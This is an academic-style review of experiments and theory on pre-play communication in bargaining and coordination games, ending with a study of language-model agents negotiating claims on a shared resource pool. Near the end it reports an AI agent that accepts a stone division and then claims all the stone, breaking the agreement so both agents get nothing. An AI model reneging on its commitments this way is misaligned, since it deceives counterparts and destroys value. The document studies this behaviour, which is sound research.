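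This border is central to the model in *The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* (2019). Under its "feigned-ignorance principle", players ignore what they have said unless they reach an agreement that leaves both at least as well off as playing without one. In Battle of the Sexes, each player averages 0.75 in the mixed equilibrium without talk, so even the player who gives way gains by agreeing to a meeting worth 1. In the 60/40 game with "split the difference", a player who expects the other to be cautious with probability c earns 60c on average from being bold and 50c + 40(1 − c) from being cautious. These are equal when c is 0.8, which gives each player 48. A player who agreed to take 40 would lose 8, so the players ignore the conversation. Under "take what you bid", playing without an agreement is worth 40, so an agreement to take 40 just qualifies.

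Raising the players' payoffs can leave them worse off. For example, two players might agree on 60 and 40 under "take what you bid", for a total of 100. Switching to "split the difference" lowers no payoff and raises what they earn when both are cautious from 40 each to 50 each. But it makes conceding unattractive, so they ignore each other's messages and earn a total of 96 on average.

The experiments in *The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* included free-form chat in which players took turns writing. The results strongly supported the prediction that talk works in Battle of the Sexes but not in Chicken. Duffy and Feltovich's small effect is therefore less likely to have been due only to the narrow messages they allowed.

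There is good reason to be more optimistic about real demand games, though. In two-move Chicken, if both players are cautious, each would rather switch to the bold move, so any agreement on definite moves that both want to keep must favor one of them. In a demand game that allows demands of 50, two players can agree on 50 each, and neither gains by changing their demand alone. Each also gets more than the 40 or 48 they would expect from the mixed equilibrium, so the feigned-ignorance principle lets the agreement stand. The Chicken results probably apply more to pairs arguing over who gets the larger share than to pairs content to split equally.

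### Menus of moves, free chat and talking in person

Cooper and colleagues' players could only choose a planned move from a menu. Players who write freely can also explain their plan, object to the other player's, or hint that they are willing to give way. Wang and Houser (2019) studied the effect of free-form messages in a pure coordination game, where players have no conflict over which equilibrium to choose. As Agranov describes the results, these messages helped because they conveyed attitudes as well as intentions, and players took both into account. A restricted format with two dimensions worked as well as free text, but one with a single dimension worked less well.

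In bargaining, "I'm asking for 60" and "I'd like 60, but I could live with 50" state the same preferred number but call for different replies. If players could send only a number from a menu, both messages would become "60", and a listener could easily mistake an opening suggestion for a firm demand.

Extra rounds of communication don't always make up for a restricted menu of messages. Cooper and Kühn, in *Communication and Cooperation*, studied a game in which cooperating was consistent with equilibrium play. Extra rounds of restricted messages did not increase cooperation, and they concluded that a limited set of messages is a poor substitute for chat. Extra rounds did help in Battle of the Sexes, perhaps because players there only need to agree on which of two places to meet, which a menu of moves can express, while sustaining cooperation may require explaining what will happen if somebody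 breaks the deal.

A simple message can be enough when players want the same outcome. In a game by Jiménez-Jiménez and Cosano (2021), two players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and if the numbers matched, both earned that amount. Agranov reports that pairs matched significantly more often when one player could send the other a suggestion. Players have as wide a range of choices as in a demand game, but both want the same number, so the suggestion only has to name it.

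He, Offerman and van de Ven (2017), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, report that face-to-face communication, where people can hear tone and see reactions, drastically increases cooperation in social dilemmas. In these games, each player does better by being selfish, but everyone would gain if all cooperated. The doctoral thesis *Cooperation, coordination and competition* identifies two main drivers of the effect. Conversation helps people work out what type of person they are dealing with, and it has commitment value, meaning people feel bound by what they said.

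Neither driver should matter quite as much in a demand game. In a social dilemma, a selfish player breaks a promise to cooperate, so the other player needs to know whether the promiser is honest. In a demand game, a selfish player who has agreed to a 60–40 split and expects the other to honor it should honor it too, because asking for more would make their demands incompatible. Talking in person could still help by making each player more confident that the other understood the deal. It could also make a player's stubbornness more apparent, which would change who gets the larger share.

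Agranov concludes that communication has had limited success in games with full information and several equilibria that favor different players. That fits the results for Chicken and for a single two-way exchange in Battle of the Sexes, but not the 95 percent that one-way talk achieved. Agranov notes that most of these experiments restricted messages to the available moves, so it is unclear whether free-form chat would do substantially better. When players had private information about payoffs, free-form chat raised coordination to 85 percent in an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2020). Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) found that messages make bargaining on eBay more successful.

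The effect of talk also depends on how closely the players' interests align. In the stag hunt, where one equilibrium is better for everyone, Agranov finds that a restricted one-way message is highly effective, while results for two-way messages vary from study to study. Talk had much less effect in a version of the stag hunt where only one player gained from reaching the efficient outcome. Two bargainers dividing a fixed sum fall between these cases, because both gain by avoiding a clash but every extra dollar for one comes out of the other's share.

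### Which divisions people choose when they can chat

Galeotti and colleagues gave 112 participants at the University of East Anglia free-form chat and recorded which divisions they agreed on. Each participant bargained in 22 scenarios, changing partners between rounds. The screen showed two or three possible contracts, each specifying an amount for both players, and the pair had two minutes to chat and click on contracts. A contract became binding if both players clicked on it, and neither got anything if time ran out first.

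This procedure is more forgiving than a demand game, where the first mismatch is final, because two players who click on different contracts can see the mismatch and change their choices. All participants could chat, so the experiment has no baseline without talk and cannot measure the effect of talk. It shows which contracts people settle on, and how they reach agreement through talk, when both can propose anything on the list.

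In six of the scenarios, the players could choose an equal contract or give one of them 120 points and the other 40. Only the size of the equal contract changed. The table shows the percentage of pairs that reached each outcome, and how many conversations involved a standoff, in which each player proposed the unequal contract favoring themselves, or a game of rock-paper-scissors.

| Equal contract | Agreed on equal | Agreed on unequal | No agreement | Standoff | Rock-paper-scissors |
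|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 95% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 70 each | 83% | 17% | 0% | 8% | 13% |
| 60 each | 79% | 13% | 9% | 18% | 11% |
| 50 each | 46% | 43% | 11% | 21% | 29% |
| 40 each | 4% | 85% | 11% | 40% | 40% |
| 30 each | 7% | 80% | 13% | 39% | 40% |

The first row is the closest to a demand game, because every contract in it adds up to 160. Almost everyone split equally, which is strong evidence that 50–50 is a focal point when the players are in identical positions and the sum is fixed. It also suggests that talking first helps little in the simplest demand game, at least for choosing a division, because most people would probably think of 50–50 on their own.

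The equal split lost support gradually as it became more wasteful. When it paid 50 each, for a total of 100 instead of 160, nearly half the pairs still chose it. When it paid 40 each, which was no more than the lower-paid player would get in an unequal contract, almost nobody chose it.

The bottom row resembles Battle of the Sexes. Both unequal contracts give each player more than 30, and their payoffs have the same 3-to-1 ratio as in the earlier example. Here 88 percent of pairs reached an agreement, while Cooper and colleagues' players managed only 55 percent with one exchange of two-way messages. The experiments differed in several ways, including binding contracts and a two-minute clock, but the result fits the idea that people can resolve a conflict if they have enough time and freedom to talk.

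Raising the winner's amount made agreement harder. Galeotti and colleagues kept the equal contract at 50 each and the loser's amount at 40, and raised the winner's amount from 70 to 120 and then 240. The share of pairs choosing the equal contract fell from 71 to 46 to 36 percent, and the share that failed to agree rose from 2 to 11 to 13 percent. The mixed equilibrium of the demand game also predicts more clashes as the gap between the two claims widens.

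#### Settling a conflict by rock-paper-scissors

Galeotti and colleagues' participants regularly simulated a coin toss by talking, which Farrell and Rabin had described but doubted people would do unprompted. The two players typically agreed to type rock, paper or scissors when the timer reached a certain number, so that neither could wait to see the other's choice, and then signed the winner's preferred contract. Pairs used this method in 25 percent of the scenarios with two unequal contracts, and it accounts for nearly half of the unequal agreements in them.

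Players hardly ever used rock-paper-scissors when there was just one unequal contract. In one such scenario, they chose between a contract that paid 60 to each player and one that paid 40 to one player and 120 to the other. In about 30 percent of conversations, one player proposed the equal contract and the other proposed the unequal one, but no pair settled this with rock-paper-scissors. People seem willing to leave the choice to chance when the options are mirror images of each other, but not when one side can claim that its option is fair.

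Messages about fairness appeared in about 25 percent of conversations that ended in an equal agreement and 11 percent of those that ended in an unequal one. Some players offered the other the better deal. These generous offers and rock-paper-scissors together account for around 60 percent of the unequal agreements in scenarios with two unequal contracts. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that long, tough bargaining was fairly uncommon.

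Standoffs were riskier, appearing in 45 percent of the conversations that ended without a deal. Still, the reported percentages imply that only about 30 of roughly 150 standoffs ran out of time, so about four in five ended in agreement. Many of these pairs might have failed to agree in a one-shot demand game, because when both players have claimed the larger share, one of them needs time to back down. The number of messages allowed before the demands could therefore matter a great deal.

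#### The equal split as a compromise

Across all the scenarios, the equal contract was also more popular when there were two unequal alternatives (40 percent of pairs chose it) than when there was only one (35 percent). This conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom of the Nash bargaining solution. Under that axiom, players who choose the equal contract from three options should still choose it after one of the other two is removed.

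Galeotti and colleagues attribute the difference to the equal split's position between two rival proposals, which lets a player who gives up on getting 120 feel that the other has given something up too. In a demand game where players can claim any amount, every unequal division has a mirror image, so the equal split is always such a compromise. An outside option for one player removes this symmetry, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly players would then favor the middle.

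### Whether people do what they announced

Losers at rock-paper-scissors almost always signed the winner's contract, though nothing forced them to. The coders recorded rock-paper-scissors in only two scenarios that officially ended without a deal, and in both, the players had clicked on the same contract a few moments after the deadline. Losers had a selfish reason to comply, since they risked getting nothing if they refused. But they could have held out in the hope that the winner would give in, and the fact that they rarely did suggests that people treat a procedure they have both accepted as settling the matter.

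Participants in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also mostly did what they announced. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either an AI, with which they could talk once beforehand or throughout the game, or another person, with whom they could talk throughout. Participants who announced a tit-for-tat strategy (cooperating at first, then copying the other player's last move) followed it 95.9 percent of the time when they could talk only beforehand and 89.6 percent when they could talk throughout. Those who made a less specific promise to cooperate if the other player did kept it 97.7 and 97.6 percent of the time, respectively.

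These high rates probably overstate how binding announcements are. People who plan to cooperate are more likely to say so, and might have cooperated without saying anything. By the end of Charness's prisoner's dilemma, in which partners changed at random, most senders announced cooperation but nearly everyone defected. Repetition gives players a reason to keep their word, which a one-shot demand game does not. No human pairs talked only before play, so the rates for that kind of talk come from people playing with a machine.

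Even when talk helps, it doesn't make people certain of each other. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), players who could communicate were more confident that their partner would cooperate, and they cooperated more. But the evidence suggests that their average confidence stayed below 100 percent. How often experienced players cooperated also still depended on the payoff for cooperating with a partner who defects, which should not have mattered if talk had removed all doubt. The equivalent in a demand game is the payoff a player gives up when the demands clash, which is larger for a player with a good outside option.

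The more a player could gain by breaking an agreement, the harder it may be to keep. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016) studied non-binding deals between players who prefer to be honest but find it hard to resist temptation. They adapted two standard bargaining solutions to this setting. Under "split the difference" (not the rule of the same name for leftover money), each player gets the value of their outside option plus half of whatever remains. Under "deal-me-out", the players split equally unless one of them has an outside option worth more than half, in which case that player gets just enough to match it.

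| Player 1's outside option | Split the difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65–35 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 80–20 | 60–40 |

In their experiment, a version of deal-me-out in which temptation limits what the players can agree to clearly performed best. If the same holds in the demand game, an outside option of 30 would not shift the agreed division, whereas Nash's calculation with a slightly uncertain sum gives 65–35. This is only a prediction for the demand game, because the experiment concerns informal agreements generally.

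Players should be least tempted to break an agreement when the agreed demands add up to the whole sum, since asking for more would then cause a clash. If two nervous players dividing 100 instead agree to ask for 40 each, the margin they left for error gives each a reason to ask for 60. This succeeds if the other keeps to 40, but if both try it, they clash.

Cheap talk can also work better when players first promise to be honest. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) invited players to sign a truth-telling oath before a coordination game with cheap talk. The oath did not change the payoffs, but coordination increased by nearly 50 percent, senders' messages became significantly more truthful, and receivers trusted them more.

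## Talk when each side has private information

The truth-telling oath made people more honest about what they planned to do. In most of the experiments so far, players had little else to lie about, because both knew all the payoffs. Real bargainers usually know something the other side doesn't, such as how strong their army is or the lowest price they would accept. A speaker can then inform the listener about their own situation as well as their plans. That information could help the pair avoid a clash, but it also affects how much the listener asks for, so the speaker may gain by lying.

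### A demand game with hidden strength

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila studied this problem with a demand game based on a 2015 model by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani. Two players divide 100. Each is either strong or weak and knows their own strength, but only the odds that the other is strong. If their demands clash, they fight, which destroys 30 of the 100. The payoffs from a fight depend on both players' hidden strength, so two players of equal strength get 35 each, while a strong player takes all 70 from a weak one.

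Players could demand 30, 50 or 70, or walk out and start a fight. Before choosing, they simultaneously sent each other a message saying "strong" or "weak", or stayed silent.

Knowing the other player's strength would help a player decide whether to fight or split equally. If half of all players are strong, a strong player who knows nothing about their opponent expects 52.5 from a fight, so they would rather fight than take an equal split of 50. If they knew the opponent was also strong, they would expect only 35 from a fight and would prefer the split.

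Weak players have a reason to lie. Suppose that half of players are strong, everyone else tells the truth, and nobody walks out. A weak player who admits to being weak gets at most 50 from another weak player and 30 from a strong one, for an average of at most 40. A weak player who claims to be strong can get 70 from a weak player and at least 30 from a strong one, for an average of at least 50. If only a third of players are strong, lying raises the average from at most about 43 to at least about 57. Casella and colleagues prove that somebody must therefore lie in any equilibrium in which nobody walks out.

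Walking out can keep people honest, but it leads to fights. In one equilibrium, everyone tells the truth, weak players demand 50 and strong players always walk out, so every pair with a strong player fights. In the experiment, players who talked directly walked out less than 5 percent of the time.

### What a mediator could add

The economist Roger Myerson showed that a mediator can make peace more likely even without money, inside information or the power to enforce anything. Each player privately tells the mediator whether they are strong or weak. The mediator then recommends a division, which takes effect if both accept, or refuses to mediate, which means a fight. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, the mediator follows these rules:

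| Messages | Half of players strong | A third of players strong |
|---|---|---|
| Both "weak" | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One "strong", one "weak" | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 | 70–30 with probability 3/4, otherwise refuse |
| Both "strong" | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise refuse | Refuse |
| Peace if everyone is honest and accepts | 87.5% | 78% |

The mediator's refusals give weak players no reason to lie. When half of players are strong, a weak player who tells the truth averages 43.75. One who lies averages 62.5 against a weak opponent but only 25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator refuses and the strong opponent wins the fight. The liar's overall average is also 43.75.

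The mediator also hides information. A strong player who receives a 50–50 recommendation can't tell whether the opponent said "strong" or "weak". If everyone is honest, the chance that the opponent is strong is 4/7, and a fight is worth 35 × 4/7 + 70 × 3/7 = 50, so the strong player is just willing to accept. Two players talking directly cannot keep each other uncertain in this way, so the mediator can do better than direct talk when half of players are strong. When only a third are strong, a strong player would need better odds than the mediator can offer, so under the best rules the mediator hides nothing.

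The plan is fragile because its incentives are so finely set. Suppose that one weak player in ten falsely claims to be strong. A strong player offered 50 is then slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, so a fight is worth about 50.3. If that 0.3 difference in expected payoff leads all strong players to reject 50, the chance of peace falls from 87.5 percent to about 53 percent.

### More honesty but no more peace

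Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 participants each, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Players got a new random partner and a new strength every round. In each session, they played 10 rounds without messages, 20 with direct talk, 20 with a computer mediator whose rules stayed on a screen in the room, and 30 with another participant as mediator. Direct talk came before the mediators in half of the sessions and after them in the other half.

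| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Pairs that avoided a fight | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| **A third of players strong** | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Pairs that avoided a fight | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Strong players told the truth more than 80 percent of the time when half of players were strong, and more than 65 percent of the time when a third were, regardless of who was listening. The computer mediator roughly doubled honesty among weak players, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more common with the computer mediator than with direct talk, and with human mediators it was about 8 percentage points less common.

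Weak players' lies explain part of the shortfall, because the computer often refused to mediate after a player claimed to be strong. In an earlier draft, Casella and colleagues counted 228 refusals in the sessions where a third of players were strong. There would have been 107 if every weak player had been honest and strong players' messages had stayed the same.

Strong players caused the rest by turning down equal splits. When half of players were strong, those who reported their strength honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 recommendations they received. When a third were strong, honest strong players never received such an offer, but many strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected the offer of 50. This did not lower their payoff, because they could get 70 from a weak opponent either by accepting the mediator's 70 or by fighting. Casella and colleagues suggest that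 some may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight.

Most of these choices were close to optimal. When half of players were strong, 93 percent of participants lost less than 5 percent of their best possible payoff when they were strong, and 64 percent did when they were weak. Strong players even accepted 50 too often, given how many weak players lied. Mistakes that reduced each player's payoff only slightly still produced many more fights than the theory allows.

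Human mediators earned 60 if both players accepted their recommendation, 20 if either rejected it and 40 if they refused to mediate, so they should have made a recommendation whenever they thought it had a better than even chance of being accepted. The earlier draft shows that they refused in 16 to 21 percent of cases in which both players said "weak", even though a 50–50 split should satisfy two weak players. When both said "strong" and half of players were strong, human mediators recommended a 50–50 split in 62 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent under the computer's rules. When a third of players were strong, they did so in 48 percent of cases, while the computer never did. These more frequent 50–50 recommendations made it less risky for weak players to claim to be strong.

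#### Whether direct talk did anything

This experiment compares two ways of talking, but it has no clean baseline without talk, because the rounds without messages always came first and Casella and colleagues treated them as practice. Their theory gives a reason to expect little effect from direct talk. When a third of players are strong, there are equilibria in which messages carry some information, but every strong player still demands 70 and every weak player still demands 50. Only pairs of weak players then avoid a fight, so peace occurs 44 percent of the time with or without messages.

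Actual play with direct talk came fairly close to this, and 49 percent of pairs avoided a fight. Strong players demanded 70 in 71 percent of cases, and weak players demanded 50 in 72 percent. Weak players who claimed to be strong demanded 70 only 21 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those who admitted being weak. Many of those who lied may have wanted to discourage an opponent from demanding 70, rather than to demand it themselves. Casella and colleagues report that the practice rounds also fit the prediction that peace is equally common without talk.

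### When most people tell the truth

People were far more honest in a Battle of the Sexes experiment by Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*. Each player earned 1 for meeting at their own favorite place and nothing if the two ended up apart. Meeting at the other's favorite paid 0.65 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4, and only the player receiving this amount knew which it was. The efficient plan is for a player with 0.9 to give way to a player with 0.65, since the pair then earns 1.9 rather than 1.65.

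Messages could only report one of the two values. Honesty is an equilibrium in two-way talk, but only narrowly. If the reports differ, the player who reported 0.9 gives way, and if they match, both players randomize. A player with 0.9 averages about 0.729 by reporting it honestly and about 0.727 by pretending to have 0.65. The lie gets them their favorite place if the other reports 0.9, but makes both players randomize if the other reports 0.65.

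Honesty is not an equilibrium when only one player talks, at least among players who care only about money. If the listener believes the speaker, a speaker with 0.9 can get 1 by claiming to have 0.65. Cabrales and colleagues therefore also considered speakers whose dislike of lying outweighs the 0.1 they would gain. These speakers always tell the truth. They insist on their favorite if they have 0.65 and give way if they have 0.9, so the pair always meets.

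In the experiment, 144 students at the University of York, 48 in each treatment, played 20 rounds with changing partners. Reports were true 78 percent of the time in two-way talk and 81 percent in one-way talk. The observed payoffs in the table are calculated from the published counts of outcomes, which give only a range for one-way talk.

| Treatment | Pairs that met: predicted | Pairs that met: observed | Average payoff each: predicted | Average payoff each: observed |
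|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 48% | 52% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Two-way talk | 73% | 63% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| One-way talk, honest speakers | 100% | 69% | 0.91 | 0.57–0.66 |

Both kinds of talk raised payoffs, one-way talk more than two-way. The difference between them was only marginally significant across all 20 rounds (p = 0.078) but clearer in the last ten (p = 0.037). With two-way talk, players who both reported their values honestly coordinated 80 percent of the time when those values differed but only 52 percent of the time when they were the same.

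When both players knew all the payoffs, one-way talk worked because the speaker claimed their favorite and the listener gave way. With private information, many speakers gave way instead. Of the speakers with 0.9, 79 percent reported it truthfully, and 87 percent of these then chose the listener's favorite. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that honesty was easier to sustain because the game repeated, so nobody was always on the losing side.

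But strengths also changed every round in the Columbia experiment, and weak players there usually hid their weakness when they talked directly. The stakes may explain more of the difference. If everyone else was honest, a speaker in York could gain 11 percent by lying, raising their payoff from 0.9 to 1. A weak player at Columbia could gain 25 or 31 percent, and telling the truth could lead an opponent to demand 70. The experiments suggest that people will give up a little money to be honest, but that bargainers can't count on a rival to admit a serious weakness.

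In both experiments, players could report a fact about themselves but could not propose a division or a meeting place. Free-form chat allows such proposals, which may help explain why players coordinated more often in the experiment by Hu and colleagues than in York, although the two experiments also had different designs. Cabrales and colleagues regard the effect of freer communication on their game as an open empirical question.

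### Haggling over one good

A buyer and a seller face a similar problem, since the buyer wants to seem less interested than they are and the seller wants to exaggerate the cost. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) proved that cheap talk cannot help either side when there is only one good. In their model, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private. The two take turns sending messages, then the seller posts a price and the buyer accepts or walks away. For every equilibrium with informative messages, there is another with uninformative messages that gives every type of buyer and seller the same average payoff as the first.

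In one example of how talk unravels, a buyer values a good at 100 with probability 5 percent, 50 with probability 30 percent, or 10 with probability 65 percent. The good costs the seller either 40 or nothing. Without talk, the seller charges 50 whatever the cost. The seller then earns 11.90 on average, and the buyer gains 2.50.

Suppose buyers who value the good at 100 or 10 say "A" and those who value it at 50 say "B". The seller's best response to "B" is to charge 50. The best response to "A" is to charge 100 if the cost is 40 and 10 if the cost is zero. If buyers did this, the seller's average gain would rise to 15.60 and the buyer's to 2.70, and every worthwhile trade would take place. But a buyer who values the good at 50 gains nothing by saying "B" and 24 on average by saying "A", so they would say "A" too. The seller can foresee this and learns nothing from the message.

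Every buyer wants the lowest price, so they would all send whatever message produces it. This was hard to prove rigorously because the seller's price also depends on a cost the buyer doesn't know. Some messages can still affect the price, as when a buyer who values the good at nothing says so, but these messages don't change what anyone earns.

#### Posted prices and sealed bids

The theorem does not apply directly to the demand game or to the sealed-bid double auction, in which a buyer and a seller simultaneously name prices and trade if the buyer's is at least as high. Suppose a good costs the seller nothing, and the buyer values it at either 60 or 100. Both naming 30 is an equilibrium, and so is both naming 50. If the buyer expects the first equilibrium and the seller expects the second, they don't trade, although both could have gained. Agreeing on 50 beforehand would let them trade without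 revealing whether the buyer values the good at 60 or 100.

In Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's model, the seller posts a price, so the two sides cannot name incompatible prices. Talk can help only by revealing values and costs, and their theorem shows that it does not do so usefully for a single good. An experiment could find gains from talking before sealed bids without contradicting this theorem, because the gains could come from agreeing on a price.

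#### Why talk works in more complicated trades

Cheap talk can help when the seller has more to learn than how much the buyer will pay. In another of their examples, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, which cost $30. Half of buyers are "sticklers" who would pay $40 for their preferred color and nothing for the other. The rest are "enthusiasts" who would pay $48 for their preferred color and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts.

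If buyers first say which color they prefer, the dealer charges $40 when it matches the car and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2. Buyers have no reason to lie. If the two colors are equally likely, an enthusiast who tells the truth gains $8 half the time, or $4 on average. An enthusiast who lies gains $6 on a car in the less preferred color and $2 on one in the preferred color, which also averages $4. Sticklers gain nothing either way. Naming a color lowers the price of a car in that color but raises the price of a car in the other, so buyers can't use the message simply to get a lower price.

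Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that talk can also matter when there are several goods, several units of the same good or repeated sales. The car example involves interdependent values, meaning that one side's private information affects how much the deal is worth to the other. The Columbia experiment is similar, because strength determines what both players get from a fight. Casella and colleagues cite Fey and Ramsay's (2010) result that a mediator cannot improve on direct talk if each side's only secret is its own cost of fighting.

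Talk that helps one side can hurt the other. In an example with two goods, the seller asks which one the buyer values more and sets prices accordingly. The seller's average profit rises from $335 to $339, while the buyer's average gain falls from $15 to $11. Refusing to answer doesn't help the buyer, because the seller can announce that they will treat silence as a preference for the first good.

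## Language-model agents that talk before drawing on a shared pool

Talking can accomplish more when there are several goods to divide and each side knows only its own needs. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) put language-model agents in this position in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Pairs of agents exchanged messages and then simultaneously claimed resources from a shared pool, and both got nothing if together they claimed more than the pool held. Other pairs claimed resources without exchanging messages. This is probably the closest an experiment with language models has come to a demand game with a no-talk baseline.

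### The rules

In each round, the pool holds 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Wood costs $1 a unit, stone $1.50 and gold $3, and each agent has $18 to spend on at most two of the three. If the two agents together claim more of any resource than the pool holds, both earn nothing that round, even from their other claims.

Each agent has three projects, and each run of a project uses up particular resources and earns the agent a fixed number of points. Agents know their own projects but not their partner's. Leftover money and resources are worthless, and the pool refills before the next round.

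Before making their claims, the agents take turns writing messages, up to five each. Each agent also has a private space for reasoning. An agent can submit its claim before the conversation ends. Its partner then learns that the claim is final but not what it is, so the claims are effectively simultaneous. After each round, each agent sees what the other claimed.

The main experiment had 720 games of four rounds each. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini or Qwen 3.5 Flash, and each model played against itself and against the other two. Yao and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own total reward. Both agents remembered the earlier rounds in half of the games, and in the rest the experimenters wiped one agent's memory after every round. They also varied whether the projects stayed the same or changed from round to round.

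### Measuring how far goals conflict

Yao and colleagues used a ratio called M/C to set how much the agents' goals conflicted. The ratio is the most the two agents could earn together, divided by the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. At 1.0, both agents can have their best outcome at once. At 0.5, they can earn only half that sum together, so a gain for one is usually a loss for the other. The experiment used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0.

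One of the published scenarios has a ratio of 0.54. Agent 1's best project earns 9 points from 3 stone, and Agent 2's earns 9 points from 3 stone and 1 wood. Either agent could earn 27 points alone by running its best project three times, but for both to do so would take 18 stone, and there are only 10. Agent 2 can also turn 2 stone into 4 points, and both agents have projects that earn a single point from gold. The table shows what they can earn from different divisions of the stone.

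| Stone for Agent 1 | Stone for Agent 2 | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 29 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shared stone is much like the sum of 100 in a demand game. Claims of 6 and 4 are compatible, while claims of 6 and 6 leave both agents with nothing. The main difference is that the agents' total earnings depend on how they divide the stone. An equal split is safe but earns them about a quarter less than they could get.

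The best total, 29, also requires one agent to settle for 2 points. An agent maximizing its own reward has no reason to accept this unless the two take turns. In another scenario at the same conflict level, the agents can earn 9 each, but the best total, 19, gives one agent 18 and the other 1. Yao and colleagues report how often pairs reached the best total. This measure counts a 9–9 division as a failure, so efficiency gives a fairer picture when goals conflict.

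Agents can make conflicting claims even when their goals are fully compatible. In one scenario with a ratio of 1.0, Agent 1 can earn its maximum of 20 points by claiming all 10 stone. Agent 2 can also earn its maximum of 20 by claiming either 10 wood or 6 stone and 2 gold. But if Agent 2 claims the stone and gold while Agent 1 claims all the stone, both earn nothing. The agents only need to use their conversation to settle which of the two equally good plans Agent 2 will follow.

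### Clashes with and without talk

Talk made clashes much less common at every level of conflict. The figures below are averages over the three models, each playing against a copy of itself.

| M/C | Rounds without a clash: no talk | Rounds without a clash: talk | Efficiency: no talk | Efficiency: talk | Best total reached: no talk | Best total reached: talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (high conflict) | 21.8% | 69.5% | 18.0% | 63.2% | 7.5% | 33.0% |
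| 0.8 | 33.0% | 81.2% | 29.0% | 75.3% | 18.8% | 54.7% |
| 1.0 (compatible) | 61.5% | 91.2% | 56.8% | 87.2% | 39.7% | 70.2% |

The no-talk baseline has only 32 rounds for each combination of model, conflict level and memory condition, so one round moves a result by 3 percentage points, and differences between the models without talk are unreliable. The overall effect of talk is not in much doubt, though. At high conflict, the 48-point gap would be more than six times its standard error even if each four-round game counted as a single observation.

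Agents playing against copies of themselves did worse than mixed pairs. At high conflict with talk, copies clashed in 30.5 percent of rounds, compared with 24.7 percent across all pairings. Half of the pairings were mixed, so mixed pairs must have clashed in only about 19 percent of rounds. Comparing the rate for all pairings with the no-talk baseline would therefore exaggerate the effect of talk, because the baseline has no mixed pairs. Two different models may more easily take different roles, with one proposing and the other accepting, much as people do when only one of them can talk. This is a guess, and the models' other tendencies could also explain the difference.

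Most of the gain from talk came from avoiding clashes rather than from dividing the resources better. Pairs got nothing from a clash, so efficiency divided by the share of rounds without one is roughly their efficiency when their claims were compatible. At high conflict, this figure was about 83 percent without talk and 91 percent with it. If talk had only prevented clashes and left this figure at 83 percent, efficiency would still have risen from 18 to about 57 percent, which is nearly nine tenths of the actual gain. The same calculation gives about nine tenths at the other two levels of conflict.

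Feltovich and Swierzbinski, by contrast, did not list fewer incompatible demands among the gains from chat between human players. The agents had much more room to reduce clashes because they played so badly without talk. If both had claimed no more than half of each resource, their claims could never have clashed. In the scenario with 10 contested stone, this would have earned them at least 22 of the possible 29 points, or 76 percent, but the agents averaged 18 percent at that conflict level. They knew that another agent was drawing on the same pool, and they saw its claims after every round. Without talking, people dividing a fixed sum would probably do better than the agents did, and so have less to gain from talk, since almost all of the human pairs in Galeotti and colleagues' fixed-sum scenario chose an equal split.

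The models also differed in how much they gained from talking. When conflict was high and the agents could talk, GPT-5 Mini still clashed with its copy in 20 to 25 percent of rounds, depending on the memory condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 30 percent. Qwen 3.5 Flash clashed in 30 percent of rounds when both agents kept their memory and 48 percent when one lost it. When goals were compatible, Qwen pairs with intact memory reached the best total in only 38 percent of rounds with talk, compared with 31 percent without.

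### Agreements broken at the moment of claiming

Some pairs agreed on a division and then clashed anyway. In one game, an agent running on Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed taking 6 stone and some gold, leaving 4 stone and the wood for its partner, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The partner checked that the stone added up to 10, accepted and submitted its claim. The Qwen agent worked out that 10 stone would let it run its best project three times, for 27 points. It announced the new plan in its last message and claimed all 10 stone. Its partner could no longer change its claim. Together they had claimed 14 stone, so both earned nothing.

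The agreement was self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense. The Qwen agent could only lose by breaking it, because the two shares used up all the stone and the partner had no reason to claim less than promised. The agent noted in its private reasoning that its partner was buying stone, but still treated the full supply as available.

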